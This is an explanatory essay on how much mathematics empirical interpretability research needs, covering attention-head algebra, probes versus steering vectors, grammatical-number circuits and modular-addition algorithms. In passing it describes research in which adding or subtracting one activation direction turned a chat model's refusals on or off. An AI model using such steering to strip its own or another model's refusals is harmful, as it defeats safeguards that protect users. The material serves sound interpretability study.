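# How far mathematical training helps in empirical AI alignment and interpretability research

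## What is mathematical maturity, and what does empirical alignment research involve?

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model or take an existing one, test its behaviour, examine the numbers inside it, and change something to see what happens. Interpretability is the branch that studies how a trained network computes its outputs. Alignment research draws its tools largely from mathematics, and people considering the field often ask how much mathematics they need.

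The advice they get differs, at least in emphasis. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, describes preventing harm from AI as partly a mathematical problem. *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, on the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's website, lists some linear algebra and adds that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". Both could be right, because "mathematics" covers several skills.

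### What mathematicians mean by maturity

Mathematicians praise students as "mathematically mature" and sometimes make maturity an unofficial course prerequisite, but they seldom define it. Soutter, McKubre-Jordens and Brogt (2018), in *Mathematical maturity*, looked for a definition that would let teachers measure it, first in the education literature and then in a survey with 93 usable replies from professional mathematicians. Several respondents said that they know maturity when they see it. Most described ways of thinking, such as abstract reasoning and fluency in the language of mathematics. Fewer named the ability to write and work with proofs, and some listed character traits like patience and curiosity.

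Published authors disagree even about who can have mathematical maturity. Steven Krantz, who wrote a book on the subject, does not expect it of most doctoral students, while other writers look for it in high schools. Soutter and colleagues concluded that the concept is too vague to guide teaching and means roughly the same thing as expertise. They recruited respondents through personal contacts and one large conference, and a single researcher sorted most of the answers, so the exact proportions mean little, though the disagreement is clear.

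Braun (2019), in *Precise Definitions of Mathematical Maturity*, makes the same complaint and proposes a replacement. He divides a student's development into intellectual, behavioural and emotional parts, then refines these with a five-strand list from the US National Research Council: conceptual understanding, procedural fluency, strategic competence, adaptive reasoning and productive disposition. The finer list helps a teacher identify what a student is missing. For example, a student who computes a derivative correctly but cannot use it to find a tangent line has procedural fluency but lacks conceptual understanding.

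These lists share a core. Mathematical maturity is the ability, gained by practice, to read and use abstract notation, definitions and proofs, and to tell a sound argument from a faulty one. In conversation, people also include knowledge of particular areas of mathematics and taste in choosing problems, and arguments about whether "maths helps" go wrong when one speaker means knowledge and the other means taste.

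Knowledge is the simplest of the four. Someone who hasn't learned about eigenvalues or the Fourier transform can learn about them from a textbook. Fluency takes longer to develop. A fluent reader recognizes a matrix acting on a vector in *Wx + b*, checks that the dimensions match, and reads on without translating each symbol.

Proof discipline is the habit of asking which assumption each step uses. In *On requests for career advice*, the mathematician Terence Tao recommends taking a standard lemma and asking what happens without one of its hypotheses. He also tells researchers to distrust a method that solves a problem too easily, because it might also "prove" stronger statements known to be false. Running a control in an experiment is a similar check.

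Taste is judgement about what is worth the effort. Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, describes it as a set of intuitions, built through research experience, that help a person find good ideas and predict which will work out. Mathematicians developed their taste on other material. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?*, an interviewer asked Tao about John von Neumann's warning that a mathematical subject too far from its empirical source risks degenerating through "abstract inbreeding", and Tao agreed that mathematics has to stay grounded. Of the four skills, taste is the one we should be most cautious about assuming will transfer to experimental work.

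### Tao's three stages

Tao has also given a popular account of how mathematical skill develops. In the pre-rigorous stage, students learn through examples, pictures and calculation. They learn, for example, that the derivative of a function is the slope of its graph. In the rigorous stage, usually reached during a university degree, they learn to do the same things formally. They define the derivative at *x* as the number *d* such that, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 for which the slope of the line between the points on the graph at *x* and *x + h* is within ε of *d* whenever 0 < |*h*| < δ. In the post-rigorous stage, mathematicians work intuitively again. They talk about infinitely small steps and cancel them like ordinary numbers, but they know when this is safe and how to turn the argument into a proof.

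Students can fail to move from the second stage to the third. Tao warns in *On requests for career advice* that many discard their early intuition and can then handle mathematics only at a formal level. Rigour, he writes, "should be used to destroy bad intuition while clarifying and elevating good intuition". Ideally, every heuristic argument suggests its rigorous counterpart, and vice versa.

*Terry Tao on rigor in mathematics* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, places the third stage, ideally, at the end of graduate study. *A Tale of Two Rigours* connects that stage with research taste and criticizes formal mathematics education for doing little to teach it beyond pairing students with a supervisor and hoping they pick it up. Tao offered the stages as career advice, and nobody in these discussions measures how many people reach the third. Still, the stages explain why two people can report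 opposite things about mathematicians in alignment research. Of two mathematicians with the same degree, one may be unable to work with a half-defined idea and so seem stuck in the rigorous stage, while the other has got past it and reasons loosely and quickly but notices when the looseness has become dangerous.

### Inside a network: "The keys on the table"

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In Levine's example, the unfinished sentence is "The keys on the table", and a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "table", is singular.

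The network turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In its basic form, a layer multiplies the incoming vector *x* by a matrix *W*, adds a vector *b*, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each coordinate, giving σ(*Wx + b*). Each coordinate of the result is a neuron. The entries of *W* and *b* are weights, which training adjusts and which stay fixed when people use the model. Activations are the values the layers compute on one input. Changing "keys" to "key" in the input changes many activations but no weights.

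Most language models are transformers, which alternate such layers with attention layers. An attention layer consists of several units called heads and moves information between positions in the text. The example requires this because the plural noun is near the start of the phrase, but the model predicts the verb from the position of "table". Each position has its own residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. At least one layer has to add something that depends on "keys" to the stream at "table".

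The model learns this through training, which minimises a loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "are" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it falls to 0.69. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss contains no term for grammar, so any internal record of singular and plural exists because it helped with prediction.

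Researchers call such a record a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. In this case the property is "the subject is plural". They often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, though they dispute the exact definition. They can look for a feature by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. As Levine points out, a successful probe may have found only a correlate that the network never uses.

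Researchers address that doubt by intervening on the model's activations. For example, they run the model on "The keys on the table", overwrite some activations with those from "The key on the table", and measure whether the prediction moves from "are" towards "is". Other interventions replace an activation with its average over many inputs, or add a steering vector to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found that each of six language models has a single direction that carries whether the subject is singular or plural. On the phrase "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the activations along that direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

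### From question to write-up

In *How I think about my research process*, Nanda divides an empirical project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses, and distilling the result for others. Exploration takes longer than outsiders expect. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, he calls mechanistic interpretability an empirical science and says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what their plan is. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes where the experiments allow it, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything.

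For example, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) worked on the same grammatical puzzle in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which examines how models learn subject-verb agreement during training. They studied open models from the Pythia family, whose developers saved copies at many points in training. Choosing the problem already involved a little mathematics. The subject can be arbitrarily far from its verb, so a simple Markov model, which predicts from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot solve the task in general.

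Next they built pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and defined the agreement gap as the average difference in log-probability between the right verb and the wrong one. They then defined two scores for any part of the network. "Necessity" is the share of the gap that disappears when they replace that part's activations with their average values. "Sufficiency" is how far the prediction moves towards the other sentence's verb when they swap in that part's activations from the other sentence, relative to how far it moves when they change the sentence itself.

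Fluency is enough to read these definitions, but proof discipline helps one see their limits, for example that the necessity score is meaningless when the original gap is close to zero. The terms can also confuse a mathematician, because in logic a condition is either necessary or not, whereas here a set of neurons can be 78% necessary. Schiffman uses "sufficient" in another sense, for a set of directions that preserves performance when everything else in the activation is removed.

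Yao and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the agreement gap, a calculus-based estimate of how much the neuron contributes. They used the scores only to generate hypotheses, and tested the candidates by intervention. In the larger model, which has about a billion parameters, they added a few hand-picked neurons to reach 21, then removed three that made no difference. The remaining 18 neurons and one attention head formed their circuit, the set of parts that carries out the task. Averaging out the circuit's activations reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, which gives the 78%. Swapping them took the gap to −2.29, for a sufficiency of 83%. All the candidate parts of the network along that route, with about 6,000 times as many neurons, scored 83% and 88% on the same two measures.

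The circuit also worked on natural sentences from Wikipedia but failed on templates with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they made several judgement calls, that a better circuit may exist, and that a second attention head carries some of the signal, and a theorem would not have settled any of these matters.

Some of the findings contradicted natural assumptions. The model handled agreement well after about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, yet the mechanism behind this behaviour kept changing, and a different attention head took over the main role. The model also did not represent singular and plural symmetrically. The neurons near the subject responded strongly to plural nouns but responded to singular nouns much like words that are not nouns. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found a similar asymmetry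 in a much smaller Pythia model with a different method. A researcher who started by defining number as a variable with two equal values could have missed this asymmetry.

Grammar is convenient to study because the right answer is always clear. The same methods apply to behaviour that matters more for safety. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues in which adding or subtracting a single direction turned a chat model's refusals on or off. Other empirical alignment research only compares how models behave after different kinds of training, without examining their internals.

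### Theorems, findings and the two claims

Some AI safety research produces theorems. One example in Levine's survey concerns FairBot, a hypothetical program that cooperates with another program exactly when it can prove, in formal arithmetic, that the other will cooperate with it. Barász and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate. The proof does not involve a trained network, and no measurement of one could refute it. An experiment can still show that a theorem's assumptions do not hold for a given system, in which case the theorem is still true but does not apply to that system.

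A single project often includes both kinds of result. Researchers have trained small networks to multiply elements of a finite group, a structure from abstract algebra, and found that the networks use an algorithm built from the group's representations. The algorithm's correctness is a theorem, as Levine notes, but researchers had to look inside the trained networks to establish empirically that they implement it.

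Two claims about mathematicians in empirical alignment research need testing. The first is that mathematical training gives them an advantage, whether through knowledge, fluency, proof discipline or taste. The second is that it leads them to replace rough ideas with formal definitions too early, prefer elegant toy problems to real models, and give too little weight to messy evidence. Nanda comes close to the second claim when he says that "academic types" often make the mistake of spending months reading papers before they write any code. Both claims may be true of the same person.

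## How much linear algebra does interpretability research need?

Interpretability researchers routinely work with vectors and matrices, so linear algebra is a good first test of whether mathematical training helps. Even so, practitioners disagree about how much of it they need. Some recommend several topics from a university course, while others say they need only dot products and matrix multiplication.

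### Two matrices inside an attention head

The standard example is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which presents a more revealing way to write down an attention head.

In the usual description, a head multiplies the residual stream vector *x* at each position by three matrices, *Q*, *K* and *V*, to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to *i*, and converts the results into positive weights *a*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, *O*, and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. But matrix multiplication is associative, so the brackets can move:

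(*Qx*ᵢ) · (*Kx*ⱼ) = *x*ᵢᵀ (*Q*ᵀ*K*) *x*ⱼ

output at *i* = *O* Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *Vx*ⱼ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ (*OV*) *x*ⱼ

An attention head's four matrices act only as two products, so researchers can study the two separately. *Q*ᵀ*K* determines which positions the head attends to, and *OV* determines what it copies from them.

The products also have low rank. In most of the models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied, the stream had 768 dimensions and each of the 12 heads worked with vectors of 64. The copying matrix *OV* is then 768 by 768, but its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is at most 64, because everything the head copies has to pass through a list of 64 numbers. Someone who knows about rank can therefore tell, before running anything, that *OV* discards at least 704 independent directions of its input and that the head can write only to a small part of the stream.

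The factored form also predicts a mistake. Suppose a one-layer model has a head that looks back at "keep" to help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What the head copies from "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". If it raises the probability of both correct phrases, it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues frequently found such errors in trained models, but those models had at most two layers and no neurons, so the analysis covers only part of a real transformer.

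Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used more advanced algebra to summarize a head. Combining *OV* with the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back gives a table of how each token, when the head attends to it, changes the score of every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so they summarized it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Here a positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own scores, as copying should. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying. The calculation took little compute because the products *AB* and *BA* have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so they could use a 64 by 64 matrix instead of the full table.

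"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" warned that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. For example, the matrix [[−1, −2], [3, 4]] has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its first entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own score.

A similar shortcut then caused a bug. To measure how strongly one head uses another's output, they needed the Frobenius norm of a long matrix product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their code reordered the product, which is valid when computing eigenvalues. But the norm depends on singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors, and reordering can change those. For example, if *A* = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and *B* = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], then *AB* is zero while *BA* has norm 1. The bug affected one diagram, and the published correction showed more interaction between heads than the original. The code had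 run without errors, and the people who wrote it knew plenty of linear algebra. Comparing the shortcut with the direct calculation on a few random matrices would also have caught the bug.

### When a single coordinate means something

Writing a vector as a list of numbers requires choosing a basis, or set of axes. The architecture gives almost no reason to prefer one basis to another in the residual stream. We can replace every stream vector *x* with *Rx*, where *R* is any rotation, and compensate by changing each matrix *W* that writes to the stream to *RW* and each one that reads from it to *WR*ᵀ. Since *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity, *WR*ᵀ*Rx* = *Wx*, so every layer receives the same input as before and the model computes the same function. But coordinate 17 now holds a mixture of the old coordinates, so a claim that coordinate 17 of the stream represents plural subjects needs evidence.

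Neurons are different, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which has length 1. If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, with length 1.41. The choice of axes therefore affects the computation. Researchers call a basis privileged when something about the model encourages features to line up with the basis's axes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues list neuron activations, tokens and attention weights as having a privileged basis, but not the residual stream or a head's queries, keys and values.

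This seemed to imply that individual stream coordinates would look unremarkable in trained models. But Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values.

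The researchers tested the rotation argument with an experiment. They trained a model with a modified normalization step, because the standard version depends slightly on the axes, and then rotated its weights at random. The loss barely changed. The model's function did not depend on the axes, as the algebra implied, yet there had been outliers before the rotation. They measured these outliers with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are common. The stream's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation brought a model's value to almost exactly 3.

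Something in training had to be favouring the axes, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attributed this to Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the update to each weight separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. It reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis in its residual stream. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that the outliers in modern models generally work as a specialized module for predicting frequent tokens.

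The algebra was right about what the network computes, but it was a mistake to expect the training process to have the same symmetry. Although a careful mathematician might have spotted the missing assumption, the question came up because Dettmers looked at the numbers.

### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

In code, a probe and a steering vector are both lists with one number per dimension, but they do different jobs. A probe *w* turns an activation *h* into a single number, *w* · *h*, while a steering vector *v* moves the activation to *h* + *v*. Mathematicians therefore call the probe a covector. Levine draws this distinction in discussing singular and plural subjects, and adds that relating a probe to a steering vector "requires an inner product", a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

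A case with two dimensions shows how far apart they can be. Suppose singular and plural subjects are equally common and produce two clouds of activations with the same bell-curve shape. The centre of the plural cloud is at (1, 0) relative to the centre of the singular one. Within each cloud, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together:

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

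The obvious steering vector is the difference between the means, (1, 0), which moves the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. As a probe, (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate and classifies about 69% of activations correctly. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate raises accuracy to about 80%. The second coordinate carries no information about number on its own, because its average is the same in both clouds, but it shares much of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting it cancels that noise. The variance of the probe's output falls from 1 to 0.36, while the gap between the averages stays at 1.

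In general, the best linear probe for two such clouds is Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference. Here that is (2.78, −2.22), which points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the mean difference. Steering in this direction would needlessly lower the second coordinate and miss the centre of the plural cloud. A stronger push would take the activation into combinations of values that the model rarely produces.

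Even the 39-degree angle depends on the units. Suppose we double the first coordinate and halve the weights that read it, so that the network still computes the same function. The mean difference becomes (2, 0), and the probe has to become (0.5, −0.8) to give the same readings. The probe's reading on the mean difference is still 1, but the angle between the two grows to 58 degrees.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, whose title refers to the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. If every activation *h* becomes *Ah* for some invertible matrix *A*, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, but a probe *w* becomes (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*. They prove that, in two or more dimensions, no nonzero rule for converting probes into steering vectors stays consistent under all such changes. The conversion therefore requires choosing an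 inner product, and people usually use the Euclidean one without mentioning it.

How much this matters depends on the part of the network. In the residual stream, normalization largely rules out stretching, and rotations don't change angles. Inside an ordinary attention head, the angles between keys can change without affecting the model's behavior. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 3, every query-key product stays the same, but the cosine between the two keys becomes 0.8. Yao, Li and Liu give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. It could discard different tokens in two such versions of the same model. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works, only that these angles can explain why.

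Yao, Li and Liu also audited well-known papers, including the work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues that Levine describes. Arditi and colleagues added a mean difference to activations, where its length matters, and removed the direction of the same mean difference from activations, where only the direction matters. Yao, Li and Liu accept both operations but argue that calling the result a single refusal direction claims more than either establishes. I think this is a fair point about wording but a weak objection to the finding, since both interventions changed the model's behaviour.

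Yao, Li and Liu accept that the angles in a lab's particular trained model are facts about that model, whatever other versions might exist. But they say that anyone who wants to generalize from those angles should check that they are stable across training runs.

### An inner product chosen by meaning

In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (2023), Victor Veitch says he first tried to learn whether the linear representation hypothesis is true, but soon turned to working out what it means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies three meanings in use and sets out to connect them: differences between related words point the same way, a linear probe can measure a concept, or adding a vector can change it.

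They work at the end of the model, where the probability of the next word *y* after the context *x* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)). Here λ(*x*) is a vector for the context and γ(*y*) is a vector for the word. Dividing one probability by another gives

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ(*x*) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The difference between the word vectors for "woman" and "man" already works as a probe for gender. If the differences for all similar pairs point the same way, one direction works for all of them. A probe fitted to data could pick up Frenchness as well as gender if the French text in the data were mostly about men, but the difference vector avoids this problem.

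Steering for gender means changing the context vector λ so that the odds of "queen" over "king" go up while the odds of French over English stay the same. The steering vector must therefore be perpendicular to the word-side direction for French. Suppose the word-side directions are (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for French. Adding (1, 0) to λ also raises the log-odds of French over English by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 0.8 and doesn't change those of French over English.

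Training does not determine which inner product to use, because replacing γ with *A*γ and λ with (*A*⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every probability unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch choose one based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and English-versus-French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. They define a causal inner product as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that, if there are enough such concepts, this inner product converts each concept's probe direction into its steering direction.

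Finding the inner product requires a further assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The paper derives a family of possible inner products from this assumption and uses the simplest, which multiplies by the inverse covariance of the word vectors. By the paper's own account, no principle justifies this last choice. The formula resembles Σ⁻¹ in the two-cloud example, but the covariance here is across words in the vocabulary, and the conversion runs from probe to steering vector.

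Park and colleagues found supporting evidence in LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. *When Language Representations Interact* applies the same kind of analysis to 28 pairs of languages in three models and finds the language directions largely separable. It's hard to know how strong this evidence is, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.016. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the orthogonality in Park and colleagues' paper and its sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), appears even where it should not. The sequel extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

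The theorems still hold, but the criticism means that a small cosine is poor evidence that the model has the structure they assume. Steering is a more direct test. If the theory describes a model well, adding a gender vector should change gender and little else. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes steering without side effects as the ideal case that the theory motivates.

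### Features that are circles or curves

The discussion so far has assumed that a concept is a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. The weak form is enough to justify trying a steering vector, but some cases are hard to reconcile with the strong form.

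The best-known cases are days of the week and months. Yao, Li and Liu recount that Engels and colleagues found that language models represent them as circles in a two-dimensional plane, that the models use the circle in their computations, and that no single direction is enough. In an idealized version, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle. Steering one day forward then takes a rotation, which is a linear map but can't be done by adding a fixed vector. For example, if we add the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Friday, the result is closest to Thursday. A probe that reads only along the axis through Monday has a similar problem, because it gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value.

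*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a more complicated shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations as it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line, and the activations for successive counts lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions.

A researcher who expects every feature to be an arrow could miss these shapes. Plotting the activations might reveal them, but knowing more theorems about arrows wouldn't. One standard method is principal component analysis, which plots the activations along the few directions in which they vary most. Researchers usually find those directions with singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into rotations and stretches. Libraries do the calculation in one line of code, but interpreting the plot and checking that the model really uses the shape take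 longer.

### What practitioners say they use

*A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, which Nanda wrote with Jess Smith, gives a short list of the core linear algebra a newcomer should understand: bases, changes of basis, the fact that a vector space need not have a natural basis, and matrices as linear maps. It lists singular value decomposition, eigenvalues and orthonormal matrices as a bonus. The core list is almost exactly what a reader needs to follow the rotation argument.

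Nanda's 2025 advice to newcomers is stricter about time. He recommends spending at most one month on the basics, including coding a small transformer from scratch, then two to four weeks on miniature research projects of one to five days each. People can fill gaps as projects expose them. In one of his exercises, the student takes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, subtracts the average activations, adds the difference to the residual stream, and checks whether the model's text becomes happier. This requires only averaging, subtraction and addition. It also avoids the trouble with probes, because a difference of means is already a steering vector and doesn't have to be converted with an inner product.

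One machine-learning researcher in an online discussion among AI safety researchers reported that about 90% of the linear algebra they had learned almost never came up. They considered it essential to have a very good intuition for dot products and to know that matrix multiplication is associative. They said a good tutor could teach a smart person to multiply matrices in an hour or two. They rarely needed eigenvectors or determinants, and got more use from basic statistics, probability, calculus and being able to understand an equation full of symbols. They acknowledged that changes of basis help with some interpretability work, and that their courses might have been unusually mediocre.

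The replies were mixed. One person largely agreed, but suggested that a researcher who rarely uses eigenvectors may be held back by not understanding them well. They constantly use logarithms of matrices in code, and warned that log(*AB*) equals log *A* + log *B* only when the matrices share eigenvalues. The correct condition is that the matrices commute, as they do when they share a full set of eigenvectors, and even then the choice of logarithm needs care. Another person argued that good empirical researchers often rely on informal models that come from mathematical intuition. A third had put nearly all their effort into engineering and research intuition, and had not found their passable mathematics a huge bottleneck, but admitted that they might not know what they were missing.

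The same caveat applies to all these reports. People who never learned about singular values can't tell how often they would have helped, while those who spent years studying them have a reason to think the time was well spent. The first researcher was also describing machine learning in general, where few people examine individual weights.

The disagreement is smaller for particular tasks. Training a probe, swapping activations between two prompts, or steering with a mean difference requires dot products, averages and keeping track of array shapes. If the method fails, the researcher can usually tell because the behaviour doesn't change. Even splitting an attention head into its two matrices requires only the associativity that the sceptical researcher considers essential.

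Other work needs more linear algebra. Working out an attention head's function from its weights requires understanding rank, and probably eigenvalues. Comparing a probe with a steering vector, or explaining a behaviour by the angles between keys, requires knowing which changes of basis don't change what the model computes. Mistakes are also hardest to see in these tasks. In the example above, two descriptions of the same network gave angles of 39 and 58 degrees, and their cosines, 0.78 and 0.53, both look reasonable on a plot.

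Demand for the second kind of work may be falling. Nanda, who helped write the 2021 framework, now thinks that fully reverse engineering a model into something humans can understand is "basically doomed", and he favours more practical uses of interpretability. For a newcomer with a month to spare, the core list and a first experiment seem more useful than another course in linear algebra. But someone who plans to compare the geometry of two models should study inner products before trusting the comparison.

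## Can mathematical knowledge reveal the algorithm a network has learned?

Linear algebra applies to every network. When a network's task is mathematical, more specialized knowledge might also suggest which algorithm the network has learned. Papers from 2023 and 2024 provide a good test of this, because several teams studied nearly identical small networks and disagreed about what they had found.

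### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113. The model scores each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of them right. It failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

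Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that values inside the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. Fourier analysis, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of sine and cosine waves, is the standard tool for such data. The matrix that turns numbers into vectors significantly used only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network relied on five of those six.

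Nanda then worked out an algorithm from the weights. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. Two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

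A third identity gives the score of each candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which here happens only if *c* is the correct answer. A network can easily do the last step with a weight matrix, because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers for each *c*. Multiplying a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b* is harder, since a matrix alone can't do that.

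The whole calculation can be done by hand for modulus 5, where 3 + 4 equals 2. At frequency 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 becomes (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 becomes (0.31, −0.95). The first two identities combine these into (−0.81, 0.59), which is the point for 2. The third identity then gives the scores in the first row below.

| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
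| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Adding a second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.69 to 2.5. With modulus 113, extra frequencies are essential, because at any single frequency some wrong answer scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network's five main frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it would score −1.97.

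The formula's predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, the first identity implies that the coefficients of the product of cosines and the product of sines are equal in size and opposite in sign. For frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 and −43.6. The five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. This reduction would be surprising if the waves were only a by-product of some other method.

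Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues explain grokking. They measured the network's performance throughout training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The wave-based mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Nanda said he had tried hard to understand the finished network and "then what happened during training just fell out".

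### The same circles, a different algorithm

A network can arrange numbers on circles without using this algorithm, which later papers call the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* by training two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one ordinary and one with its attention weights held constant. Both arranged the numbers on circles, but only the ordinary one used the Clock.

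The other network used an algorithm they named the Pizza, which starts by averaging the points for *a* and *b*. The midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network has to work out which line it is. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value between them. The approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t* then doubles the angle, so that the score for *c* becomes roughly

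|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The extra factor distinguishes the two algorithms. Both 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 equal 2 modulo 5. At frequency 1, the Clock gives this answer a score of 1 for both sums, whereas the Pizza gives it 1 for the first and 0.31 for the second. On a 12-hour clock face, the Pizza can fail completely. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre and the Pizza can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

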